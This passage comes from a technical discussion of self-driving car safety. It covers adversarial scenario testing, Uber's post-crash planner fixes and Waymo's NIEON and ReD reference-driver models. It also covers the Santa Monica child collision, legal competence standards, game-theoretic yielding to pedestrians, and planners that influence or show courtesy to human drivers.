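Engineers can't discard every attack that leaves the car too little time to react, because the car may have put itself in that position. The collision at the stopped bus, for example, is unavoidable at 30 mph but not at 19. A better check is to rerun the scene from several seconds earlier and see whether any reasonable speed or path would have prevented the collision. If only an unreasonably low speed would have prevented it, the attack is useful for studying how to reduce injuries but a poor guide to how the car should normally drive.

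### From a failure to a changed planner

Finding a failure makes the car safer only if engineers then change something. Uber's repairs after the Tempe crash are an unusually well-documented example, although they followed a death rather than a simulated attack.

The engineers first had to reproduce the failure. The car had recorded what each sensor detected, how the software classified Herzberg and what it planned to do. From this data, investigators could trace the crash to software that lost her tracking history, did not predict her path and suppressed braking. An instruction to "avoid pedestrians" would have fixed none of these faults, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

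Uber changed the prediction software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It also added crossing the road away from a crosswalk to the list of things a pedestrian might do. In emergencies, the car would brake without the one-second delay, even if braking could only reduce the force of the collision. Uber also allowed the braking to build up four times as fast and reactivated Volvo's emergency braking as a backup.

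When Uber reran the crash in simulation, the new software correctly identified Herzberg 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before impact. At that distance, the car could stop in time by braking at only about 2.5 metres per second squared, so the better prediction made emergency braking unnecessary.

The braking changes would reduce harm even when prediction fails. If the new software had recognized the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, as the old software did, the new braking rules would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 23 mph. On Monfort and Mueller's injury curve, that reduction would cut the chance of a serious or fatal injury from about 80% to 28%.

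One successful rerun doesn't show that the car can handle jaywalkers in general, since engineers can tune software to pass a single test. They should vary the pedestrian's speed, clothing and direction, change the lighting, and replace the bicycle with a pushchair or a shopping trolley. An automated search can then start from the old failure and look for the most similar scenario in which the repaired car still crashes.

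Engineers also have to rerun old tests after a repair, because the repair can create new dangers. Uber had introduced the braking delay to prevent false alarms, so removing it could have brought them back. The company shortened the delay gradually, testing as it went, and reported no increase in needless hard braking. But it had also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, and by the time of the NTSB report it was testing only on a one-mile loop. Its results are therefore weak evidence about false alarms at the speed of the original crash.

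In 2024 Cruise recalled the software in 1,194 units because unexpected braking could cause a vehicle close behind to hit the car, according to the company's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). NHTSA had begun investigating hard braking by Cruise cars in December 2022.

Suppose a change prevents one serious pedestrian collision every 10 million miles, but makes the car brake hard for no reason once every 1,000 miles. If one in 5,000 of those false alarms leads to a rear-end crash, the change causes two such crashes for every pedestrian collision it prevents. It may still be worthwhile, because rear-end crashes at city speeds usually cause less harm, but the designers have to compare the injuries it prevents with those it causes. They may also find a better fix, such as slowing gently when the software's confidence is low and braking hard only when it is higher.

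The right repair depends on the cause. If the car can't see past a bus, a rule limiting its speed will help more than better prediction. If it detects a pedestrian but predicts the wrong movement, engineers need to change the prediction. If a learned policy was trained on too few examples, they can add the failure and its variations to the training set, along with similar scenes in which nothing goes wrong, so that the policy doesn't become overly cautious.

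### Training a car against its attacker

Adding failures to the training set by hand is slow, so some researchers let the attacker and the car learn together. In *CAT* (closed-loop adversarial training, 2023), Linrui Zhang, Zhenghao Peng, Quanyi Li and Bolei Zhou turned recorded traffic scenes into attacks on a car while it was learning to drive, and adapted the attacks as the car's driving changed.

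*SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of CAT in which a traffic-prediction network proposes 32 possible paths for another vehicle over the next eight seconds. To pick an attack, the software compares these paths with the car's last five drives through the scene and chooses the one that would have caused a collision in the most drives, at the earliest moment. The car then practises in the altered scene. Attacks become more frequent as training goes on, so the car can learn basic driving first.

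ScenGE reports that a car trained on its attack scenarios collided in 3.1% of test scenes on routes it had not seen, compared with 4.3% for a car trained on attacks from the best rival method. But the tests used the same eight types of situation as the training, so they don't show how the car would cope with other kinds of danger.

Stoler and colleagues ran a harder test. They trained each car with CAT, GOOSE (another attack method), SEAL (their own method), or no attacks, then tested every car on CAT's attacks and on difficult recordings of real traffic. The table gives the median of four training runs for each result, so the rows don't always add up to 100%.

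| Training | CAT attacks: reached goal | Crashed | Left the road | Hard real scenes: reached goal | Crashed | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 32% | 46% | 22% | 28% | 38% | 33% |
| GOOSE | 25% | 47% | 31% | 19% | 42% | 36% |
| CAT | 32% | 32% | 40% | 24% | 38% | 37% |
| SEAL | 42% | 32% | 24% | 38% | 29% | 33% |

Training with CAT made the car much less likely to crash under CAT's attacks, but much more likely to leave the road, so it reached its goal no more often than a car trained without attacks. Counting only collisions with the attacker would have made the training look successful. In the hard real scenes, the CAT-trained car crashed just as often as the other car and reached its goal slightly less often. In one, it began to merge, hesitated and slowed down, and the vehicle behind hit it. The human driver in the recording had merged safely.

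SEAL's attackers drive more like people. A neural network predicts how close an attack will come to a collision and how much it will make the car change course or speed. The attacker also reacts to the car during the scene, using manoeuvres learned from simulated driving. In one example, the attacker slowed down to let the car catch up, then moved away at the last moment, causing a near miss.

SEAL gave the best results in both sets of scenes, which supports the researchers' argument that realistic attacks are more useful for training than aggressive ones. But the researchers designed both SEAL and the comparison, and even their best car reached its goal in only 38% of the hard real scenes. The human drivers' recorded paths succeeded in 97% of those scenes when replayed in the simulator.

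## Judging the car against a model of an attentive human driver

When a car crashes in a test, engineers have to decide whether it drove badly or whether nobody could have avoided the crash. They need a standard for this even if they never trained the car to copy people, because without one a company could call any crash unavoidable. If they compared the car with a perfect driver, who reacts instantly and brakes as hard as the tyres allow, every real car would fail some of the tests.

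Many developers and regulators use a reference driver, a model of how a specified human driver would respond. The car has to do at least as well as this model in the same situation, but it doesn't have to imitate it and can respond in ways that no person could.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) discusses two ways to set a pass mark. Designers can set a maximum rate of dangerous behaviour, such as one incident in a given number of hours, or require the car to prevent every crash that a reference driver would prevent. A good overall rate can hide one type of crash that the car handles badly. But beating a reference driver in every variation of every scenario is impractical, so Waymo compares the car with the reference driver across groups of similar scenarios.

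### A driver who never looks away

Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". This driver is never drunk, drowsy or distracted and is always looking at the danger, which makes NIEON a tougher standard than the average driver. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that no such person exists.

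The model first has to determine when the driver responds. In a laboratory, the clock can start when a light comes on, but *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often has no such clear moment. Waymo starts the clock at the first surprising evidence. For each type of scenario, its researchers define what an attentive driver would expect, for example that the car ahead will keep its speed, and the surprising alternative, that it is braking hard. They then mark the time T₁ when evidence for the alternative first appears and the time T₂ when that evidence is complete. The response time is

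t = a + b × (T₂ − T₁)

The researchers get a and b by fitting the formula to recorded crashes and near-crashes in which the drivers had their eyes on the road. Suppose a is 0.4 seconds and b is 0.6. If another car swerves across within 0.3 seconds, the driver responds 0.58 seconds after the first sign of it. If the car drifts across over 2 seconds, the driver takes 1.6 seconds. A model with one fixed response time would give the same time for both cases.

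This method still leaves room for judgement, because people mark T₁ and T₂ by hand, following written guidelines. NIEON also uses a single response time for each situation, although real drivers' response times vary.

Once NIEON responds, its deceleration increases at 30 metres per second cubed to a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared, which takes about 0.28 seconds. Waymo runs each scenario three times, with braking alone, braking and swerving left, and braking and swerving right, and keeps the best valid result. This makes NIEON harder to beat, because a real driver has to pick a direction without knowing how it will turn out.

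The comparison is lenient in one respect, however, because NIEON starts with the speed and position the Waymo car had when the conflict began. This isolates the emergency response, but it also means that if the car approached too fast, NIEON starts out too fast as well.

### What the car has to do to pass

Kusano and colleagues describe a test that counts both collisions and "serious injury events". A collision between vehicles is a serious injury event if somebody's estimated chance of serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 10% for most pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 1.5% for child pedestrians. To pass, the car must match or beat NIEON on both measures in every group of scenarios, such as vehicles cutting across its path. It must also do so for all vehicles together, and for all pedestrians and cyclists together.

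Waymo makes NIEON respond faster to pedestrians and cyclists by lowering the parameter a. This holds the car to a higher standard where a collision is likely to do the most harm.

Scenarios in which NIEON always avoids a collision, or never can, are little help in judging which driver is better. Waymo's engineers therefore vary NIEON's response time and check whether its failure rate in each group of scenarios changes significantly. If it doesn't, they add more scenarios to that group.

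The test doesn't estimate the risk of a second crash. If the car avoids a collision by stopping abruptly or swerving into the next lane, another driver may hit it. Waymo left this risk out because estimating it would require predicting what other drivers would do. A planner that minimizes total risk has to make that prediction. Because the test leaves it out, a car can pass without having chosen the safest manoeuvre.

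### Replaying ten years of fatal crashes

For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), Waymo requested records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Chandler was part of the area where Waymo ran its driverless taxis. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the crashes, and its experts did not know who would use the results or why.

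The researchers kept 72 crashes that involved suitable vehicles and roads. They ran 91 simulations, each replacing one vehicle with a simulated Waymo car. In 52 of these, the Waymo replaced the "initiator", the road user who made the first surprising move, such as running a red light. In the other 39, it replaced the "responder", who had to react.

When the Waymo took the role of the driver who started the crash, it avoided every crash. This good result is unsurprising, because a car that obeys signals and speed limits doesn't start many of the crashes that people start. When the records didn't show which driver had run a red light, the researchers assumed it was the other driver, not the Waymo.

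As the responder, the Waymo prevented 32 of the 39 crashes (82%) and made four less severe. The other three were largely unchanged because another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

Waymo later ran NIEON through the 16 responder cases in which its car had to brake or swerve urgently, leaving out the three rear-end crashes.

| Driver | Prevented | Less severe | Not improved | Cut in serious injury risk |
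|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12 | 4 | 0 | 93% |
| NIEON | 10 | 5 | 1 | 84% |

The Waymo left 7% of the original serious injury risk, less than half the 16% that NIEON left. But the Waymo prevented only two more crashes than NIEON, and 16 cases from one city are too few to show how much better it would do elsewhere.

As responder, the Waymo prevented another 20 crashes without an emergency manoeuvre, through ordinary driving such as keeping to the speed limit and leaving enough space. That is more than the 12 it prevented by braking hard or swerving, which supports the case for defensive driving. The comparison with NIEON leaves out any advantage the car had over a human driver in those 20 cases.

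Waymo ran its own software in its own simulator, though it assumed fairly slow computer processing, which should make the results conservative. It ran each case only once, so it's unclear how the results would change if the reconstruction were slightly wrong. Scanlon and colleagues also warn against treating the results as a full estimate of safety. Crashes between human drivers can't include mistakes that only software would make, such as when a Cruise car pulled over with a woman under it.

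### ReD, a more complete virtual driver

In June 2026 Waymo announced ReD, a reference driver it developed with Delft University of Technology. According to Waymo (2026), NIEON mainly models when a person would react, while ReD also simulates how the person interprets the situation and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. ReD needs no hand-marked start and end times, so Waymo could run it on thousands of scenarios.

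*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind ReD. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that people act to minimize surprise, the mismatch between what they observe and what they expect and prefer. The model applies this theory to driving in four repeated steps.

First, it observes the other vehicle much as a person would, from the size of its image and how fast that image grows. For a vehicle of width W at distance d, approaching at speed v, the image grows at about

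W × v / d²

At three times the distance, the image of a vehicle approaching at the same speed grows only a ninth as fast. The model can't detect growth below a certain threshold, so it may take longer to detect that a distant car is braking.

Second, the model generates many paths the other vehicle could take. It favours paths that follow the rules of the road, since otherwise it would brake for every oncoming car in case that car crossed the centre line. Once a car starts to cross, the model no longer assumes that car's driver will obey the rules.

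Third, the model adds up the surprise that has built up under its current plan and searches for a new plan once the total passes a set threshold. An obvious danger produces a lot of surprise at once and triggers a quick response, while an ambiguous one takes longer. The simulation therefore produces the response time without a separate formula.

Finally, the model compares a limited number of new plans. It ranks plans higher if they avoid a collision or reduce its severity, keep a safe distance, stay in the lane and avoid harsh braking or steering. It also includes a 0.2-second delay for the driver to move a foot between the pedals.

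The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match how people behave when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car crosses into their lane. They then tested it, with the same settings, on data from a Canadian driving-simulator study in which another car pulled out of a side road without yielding. The model reproduced the main features of people's responses there too. This result is the best evidence that the model works more generally, because the researchers had not fitted it to that situation.

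Waymo says ReD can also show how a competent driver anticipates risks and keeps a conflict from arising. This would fill the biggest gap in NIEON. The claim is plausible because the research builds on an earlier model that dealt with blocked views. But in all three tests, another vehicle creates a conflict and does not react to the driver. None shows how slowly a careful person would drive past parked cars with children nearby.

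Waymo has released the research code under a licence that allows academic but not commercial use. Outside researchers can therefore test the model in situations that Waymo didn't choose.

### The collision in Santa Monica

The gap in NIEON became a subject of public argument after a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo braked from 17 mph and hit a child at under 6 mph. Waymo said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph, and it called the difference a demonstration of its technology's "material safety benefit".

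If the modelled figure is right, the lower impact speed reduces the chance of serious or fatal injury. That chance is about 9% at 14 mph and 3% at 6 mph on Monfort and Mueller's injury curve for an average pedestrian aged 16 or over.

A car braking within NIEON's published limits slows from 17 to 14 mph in about 2.1 metres and from 17 to 6 mph in about 4.1 metres. These distances suggest that, if the Waymo and the modelled human braked equally hard, the Waymo started braking about two metres, or roughly a quarter of a second, earlier.

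The Waymo could have stopped in time from a slightly lower approach speed. The modelled human could also have stopped in time from 11 mph, even with the slower reaction, assuming the child was in the same place.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, made his main objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* He argued that NIEON, the model of an attentive human driver, measures the response to a child who has appeared, but not whether the car should have been more cautious beforehand. He argued that a child stepping out between vehicles is a normal part of school drop-off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

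Koopman made the same objection about an incident six days earlier, when a Zoox robotaxi collided with an opening car door. Zoox said contact was unavoidable once the driver of the parked car opened the door. But a careful driver who saw somebody in a newly parked car might have slowed down or moved over before the door opened.

The objection is strong, because the school traffic and the other children nearby were reasons to expect someone to step out. But it doesn't establish how fast a careful driver would have gone. Investigators could get some evidence by measuring the speeds of human drivers on that street at drop-off time, although many of those drivers may not be careful. Waymo could also run ReD from further back and let it set its own approach speed.

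Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would show what the child was doing before emerging. Without the video, outsiders can't readily check the 14 mph figure.

The official investigations have so far established more about what happened than about whether the car was cautious enough. In March, NTSB investigators placed the collision about 40 feet past the end of the 15 mph school zone.

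That distance doesn't show whether the Waymo had broken the 15 mph limit. It could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph before braking by accelerating at only about 0.8 metres per second squared. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reported that federal investigators had concluded the car did not behave recklessly, but the NTSB's preliminary report contains no such conclusion and leaves the probable cause open.

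NHTSA is examining the car's caution more directly. It asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and groups of children, and requested video of the 30 seconds before the collision. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions but not the answers.

### What the law expects of a driver

British law judges drivers by what a "competent and careful" driver would do. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar standard to self-driving vehicles, which should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Such drivers slow down near schools as well as braking promptly, so a good result against NIEON would be only part of the evidence that a car meets this standard.

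In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving considered licensing justified only if automated systems promised "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which it called a positive balance of risks. This standard concerns total harm, while a reference driver is usually used to judge individual situations.

A car can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose human drivers in a city seriously injure 100 people a year, and automated cars covering the same distance would injure 40. The balance is positive. But if ten of those 40 were pedestrians whom any careful driver would have avoided, the cars would fall short of the British standard in those ten cases. Licensing the cars would prevent 60 serious injuries a year but would not excuse the ten that a careful driver would have avoided.

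Conversely, a car might match a careful driver in every test and still injure many people because of a software fault that the tests didn't trigger.

The balance also depends on which human drivers serve as the baseline. The overall human crash rate includes people who are drunk, speeding or on the phone, so it is easier to beat than the rate for careful drivers alone, which is difficult to estimate. Scanlon and colleagues cite research in which drivers who weren't using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting.

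The British act combines the two approaches, since it also aims for automated vehicles to make the roads safer overall. This seems the better policy, because the overall safety record shows whether the technology reduces harm, and the individual standard lets an injured person question how a particular car drove.

United Nations rules for automated lane keeping also use a competent and careful human driver as a benchmark, and offer two models for deciding which crashes such a driver could prevent. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, question how competent and careful these models are. In some reference models, the driver recognizes a lane change only after the other car has moved a set distance sideways, whereas a person might notice its sideways speed sooner. If the modelled driver reacts too late, more crashes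 count as unpreventable and the rules become less strict for the automated car.

The broader UN rules approved in June 2026 also include a competent-driver standard. A manufacturer could use a model like NIEON to support its claim about how its cars respond in emergencies, but it would need other evidence that they slow down enough before an emergency begins.

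## Cars that always yield and cars that push forward

A careful driver lets people cross and leaves room for other cars to merge. If an automated car does this every time, people may learn that they can step out or cut in ahead of it at little risk. The car then makes slow progress, and its designers may be tempted to make it yield less often.

### Chicken at the crosswalk

Economists model this kind of contest as a game of chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves first. Suppose a pedestrian and a car are about to reach the same spot at the same time, and either would lose five seconds by giving way. Suppose also that a collision is as bad as losing five million seconds, or about 58 days.

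| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | Both lose 5 seconds | Only the pedestrian loses 5 seconds |
| Pedestrian crosses | Only the car loses 5 seconds | They collide, and each loses 5 million seconds |

If q is the chance that the car keeps going, the pedestrian loses an average of q × 5,000,000 seconds by crossing and 5 seconds by waiting. Crossing is therefore better only if q is below one in a million. A human driver might be drunk or looking at a phone, so q is usually well above that. If the car always stops, q is zero and the pedestrian should always cross.

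Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) makes this argument using game theory. In an earlier summary for city planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball observed that pedestrians usually yield to cars today, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose. Once they trust automated cars to stop, pedestrians can cross at will, and cyclists can ride in the middle of the lane. Automated cars might also cut in front of each other, since each can count on the other to brake.

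Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes the three futures that Millard-Ball considered. Pedestrians might take over city centres, with cars dropping their passengers at the edge. Cities might instead put up fences and fine people for crossing. Or people might keep driving themselves, because a human driver can still make pedestrians give way.

People can safely step in front of a car that always yields only if it has room to stop. With a half-second reaction and hard braking, a car needs about 18 metres to stop from 30 mph, but only 3.5 metres from 10 mph. Nobody can safely step out 15 metres in front of the faster car, however cautious its software, so cars that always yield are easiest to exploit on slow, crowded streets.

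The delay for a car that always yields depends heavily on how many people cross. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random and never wait, and the car needs five seconds in which nobody steps out. If one pedestrian arrives every 10 seconds on average, the car waits about 1.5 seconds. At one every 2 seconds it waits about 17 seconds, and at one every second it waits well over two minutes. Outside a stadium, the car would in effect be stuck, which is the freezing problem.

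On most streets in 2026, most cars still have human drivers, so someone who steps out in front of a robotaxi may have to cross another lane whose drivers are less predictable than the robotaxi.

### Whether a car needs a threat

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) considered how a car could get past people who exploit its caution. They concluded that if the car and the person can signal their intentions only through their positions, the best strategy for each must include some chance of letting a collision happen. Otherwise, the other could take advantage every time.

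Their model, Sequential Chicken, divides the approach into squares and turns. On each turn, the car and the pedestrian each choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). If the car is *y* squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is *x* squares away, the value of the situation is

v(y, x) = value of the game with outcomes v(y−1, x−1), v(y−1, x−2), v(y−2, x−1) and v(y−2, x−2)

The software works backwards from the possible endings, a collision or one side passing first, and finds a Nash equilibrium at each step. When the two sides are equally far away, each should choose at random between slow and fast, with the chance of slowing down rising towards one half as they get closer. Usually one side slows first and the other goes through, but very occasionally neither slows and they collide.

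Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried this with a real vehicle and 27 people, who each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, less than half a mile an hour. The pedestrians had to put a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them down too. A passenger could cut the power by releasing a switch.

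The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour well, but only if they considered a "collision" about as bad as a three-second delay. Soni and Fox would expect people in real traffic to consider it as bad as a delay of millions of seconds. They suggest that the pedestrians were mainly protecting their personal space. If so, a car might only need to come uncomfortably close to people to make them yield, without ever risking an impact.

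A simpler explanation is that the pedestrians knew somebody would stop the vehicle. The passenger had to make three emergency stops, and each time the pedestrian admitted deliberately testing the passenger. The pedestrians said they would not have been so aggressive without the safety switch. These three cases directly show people exploiting a vehicle they trust to stop.

A real threat not to stop is harder to justify for a fleet than for a single car. In the payoff table, a car that refused to stop slightly more than once in a million encounters would give every rational pedestrian a reason to wait. But some people would step out anyway, because they are children, drunk, or not looking. If a fleet had a million such encounters a day and 1% of the pedestrians stepped out regardless, its cars would deliberately hit somebody about every 100 days. The threat might not even work, since nobody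 watching traffic can tell a car that always stops from one that stops 999,999 times in a million.

People also don't play these games as the theory recommends. Harris (2017), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, had pairs of students repeatedly choose between buttons worth 4, 6 and 12 points. In one version, both got nothing if they pressed the same button, much as two drivers lose if they take the same gap. In the obvious stable outcomes, one player presses 12 and the other presses 6, but only 4 of the 19 pairs came close to either outcome. Harris also doubts that courts or insurers would accept a crash caused by a random number in a car's software.

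Cars that push forward also raise a fairness objection. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review of this research, says that in the model, the side that would suffer more from a crash should yield more often. A car that followed this advice would go ahead of pedestrians more often because they are easy to hurt, while a planner that minimizes total harm would have a reason to slow down for them.

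Waymo's taxis already complete their trips in crowded cities, so a car can evidently make progress without a policy of sometimes hitting people. How much time it loses to people who take advantage of its yielding is still an open question.

### How people treat cautious cars

The best field evidence is about drivers. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched nearly 26,000 short traffic recordings made by Waymo cars. They found 706 cases of a human driver cutting in ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 of one cutting in ahead of another nearby vehicle.

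| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of another vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68% | 52% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9% | 14% |

The median gap was about 2 metres shorter in front of the Waymo, and most of the difference remained when the researchers compared cases at similar speeds. But very short gaps were less common in front of the Waymo.

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a Waymo's tendency to yield, or they may correctly judge that it brakes reliably and so needs less room. The entering drivers' higher relative speed supports the second explanation, although Alhuraish and colleagues see it as a sign of exploitation. In 91% of the cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, the Waymo was not closing on the other car when that car entered. A short gap is much less dangerous when it is steady or growing, but it can shrink quickly if the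 entering driver then brakes.

In a Dutch field test that Alhuraish and colleagues cite, 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of an approaching car they thought was automated than in front of an ordinary one. A person was secretly driving the "automated" car, so the drivers were probably responding to its label rather than to how it drove. But people who know they are in a test may take chances they wouldn't take on the way to work.

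Drivers also differ in how they react to automated cars. Ma and Zhang (2022) questioned 36 drivers in a web-based experiment for *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*. Those with an aggressive or moderate style felt more anxious around automated cars than around human-driven ones, and were more likely to choose an aggressive response. Anxiety is a different motive from exploiting cars that yield, and it might fade as drivers get used to automated cars.

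If drivers do crowd Waymo's cars, this hasn't led to more rear-end collisions. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes serious enough to report to the police.

Automated vehicles could also change how people drive around everyone else. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 drivers in a simulator and raised the share of automated trucks from 20% to 80%. The drivers left longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and neither gap changed as the share of trucks rose. But the proportion of following time they spent behind a truck rose from 8% to 48%, so someone who looked only at the average gap might wrongly conclude that automation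 had made people more cautious.

The evidence on pedestrians is thinner and mixed. In *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, pedestrians said they were more cautious towards automated cars in two of three situations. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* argues that people are already starting to exploit robotaxis in Phoenix, but its main example, a man who walks in front of a Waymo against the signal, is imaginary. Pranks and obstruction do happen, but nobody has yet shown that they are common enough to slow a city's robotaxis much.

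### Planning to make people give way

A car can also avoid being exploited by acting first. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) observed in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that most planners predict where other drivers will go and then stay out of their way. This makes a car defensive and hard to read. They built a planner that also predicts how other drivers will respond to the car's actions.

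Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, explains the mechanism. The researchers first recorded people in a driving simulator and inferred what they seemed to care about, such as keeping their speed, staying in the lane and avoiding other cars. This gives a reward function for the human driver, a weighted sum of those features. The planner then treats the encounter as a game in which the automated car moves first and the human responds. It chooses the action

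u_car* = the u_car that maximizes R_car(x, u_car, u_human*(x, u_car))

Here, x is the current situation, R_car is the car's reward, and u_human* is the human driver's predicted best response to the car's action, u_car. This planner can change the human driver's path by choosing a different u_car, whereas an ordinary planner would treat that path as fixed.

The car's planner produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed by hand. The car merged in front of a human driver to slow them down or to reach its own goal sooner. It blocked two lanes so that the driver behind would move to a third. At a junction it backed up slightly, which prompted the other driver to go first. When real people drove the other car in tests, they tended to respond as intended.

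The same mathematics can produce a predator-style strategy, such as cutting in to make another driver brake, or a polite one, such as backing up to let another driver go first. The difference comes from the reward function and from how much the plan depends on the other driver's response.

### When the driver doesn't respond as predicted

Suppose an automated car travelling at 12 metres per second pulls in 8 metres ahead of a driver travelling at 15. The planner's model predicts that the driver will react within a second and brake at 3 metres per second squared. The driver would close 3 metres before braking and another 1.5 while slowing to the automated car's speed, leaving 3.5 metres between them. But if the driver is looking at a phone and takes three seconds to react, they will hit the automated car after 2.7 seconds unless it speeds up.

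A planner that influences people puts the car where its safety depends on predicting them correctly. If its model of them is faulty, the mistake is more dangerous than it would be for a defensive planner with the same model, which would have waited or left more space.

Searching for the best manoeuvre makes this worse, because the planner will tend to choose manoeuvres that its model gets wrong. For example, if the model overestimates how readily people brake in certain situations, cutting in will look especially attractive there.

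Some drivers also do the opposite of what the planner predicts. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some participants described cars with this kind of planner as aggressive or reckless. Several then kept further back. Another preferred to overtake such a car to get away from it, so a manoeuvre meant to slow a driver down could make that driver speed up.

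To keep the calculation manageable, the planner in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) models each automated car's influence on only one driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed. In the example above, the driver who brakes for the automated car may have another car close behind. A planner that ignores this third car could cause a crash even if it correctly predicts that the driver will brake.

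Researchers have tried to improve the car's model of another driver during the encounter. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh and colleagues let the car probe other drivers, for example by inching forward at a junction to see whether they give way. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) shows how passive observation can mislead, using a simulated driver stuck behind an automated car travelling at about 20 metres per second. If the car only observes, it infers with growing confidence that the driver wants to go at that speed. If it varies its own speed, it can detect that the driver wants to go faster and then prompt a lane change, which raised the driver's speed by 20% in the simulation.

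Probing other drivers' reactions is reasonable if the car can still abandon the manoeuvre when they don't respond as hoped. It usually can when inching forward at walking pace, but not when braking in front of somebody on a motorway to learn how attentive they are.

### Adding a cost for courtesy

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noticed that cars were becoming more aggressive as planners got better at modelling people. A planner that cares only about its own safety, speed and comfort will exploit a driver's willingness to brake once it can predict it. Their remedy was to charge the car for the inconvenience it causes:

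C = C_self + λ × max(0, C_other(with the car's plan) − C_other(baseline))

C_self is the car's usual cost, C_other is the other driver's, and λ sets the weight given to courtesy. The car is penalized for raising the other driver's cost above the baseline but not rewarded for lowering it. In simulation, a higher λ made the car leave a larger gap when it merged, or merge behind the other driver. It also waited in the junction before turning left, while the selfish version turned at once and forced the oncoming driver to brake.

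The choice of baseline can change who goes first. Sun and colleagues considered three baselines: how well the other driver would do if the car weren't there, if it did everything possible to help, or if it carried on as before. When the other driver wanted to turn right into the car's path, the first two baselines made the car slow down and let the driver in. With the third, the "courteous" car went first, because the driver would have had to wait for it anyway.

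The courtesy term also brought the planner's paths closer to those in recordings of human traffic, so human drivers make this concession too. The term is useful for a risk-reducing car because it penalizes the car for forcing others to brake hard. But it measures inconvenience, using the same uncertain model of the other driver, so it can't replace an estimate of what happens if that driver fails to brake at all.

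### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo made its cars more assertive in 2025. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that the company wanted the cars to be "confidently assertive" because their earlier caution was disrupting traffic (summarized in Wilkins, *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*).

Ludwick's example was a delivery truck stopped in the lane. The law prohibits crossing the double yellow line, but waiting behind the truck blocks the street, so people check for oncoming traffic and carefully go round. Waymo's cars now do the same. The example is similar to Elluswamy's puddle, and a risk calculation could well support going round, because a queue forms behind a car that waits, and some drivers in that queue will pull out around it with a worse view of oncoming traffic.

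That reasoning doesn't cover the illegal U-turns, aggressive lane changes and rolling through crosswalks that the same article lists. Rolling through a crosswalk saves a few seconds by making pedestrians wait. Wilkins also links the new style to a dog and a cat that Waymo cars hit in San Francisco, but gives no evidence that assertive driving caused either collision.

Tesla lets the person supervising the car choose how aggressively it drives. In October 2025 the company added a Full Self-Driving profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing "Hurry" profile. NHTSA soon asked Tesla for information about the profile.

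Driving at 35 mph instead of 30 saves 17 seconds per mile. If a pedestrian steps out just far enough ahead for a car going 30 to stop in time, a car going 35 will hit them at about 20 mph. People outside the car bear most of the added risk. Frequent lane changes similarly add risk for the drivers who have to make room.

### Signals, right of way and threats

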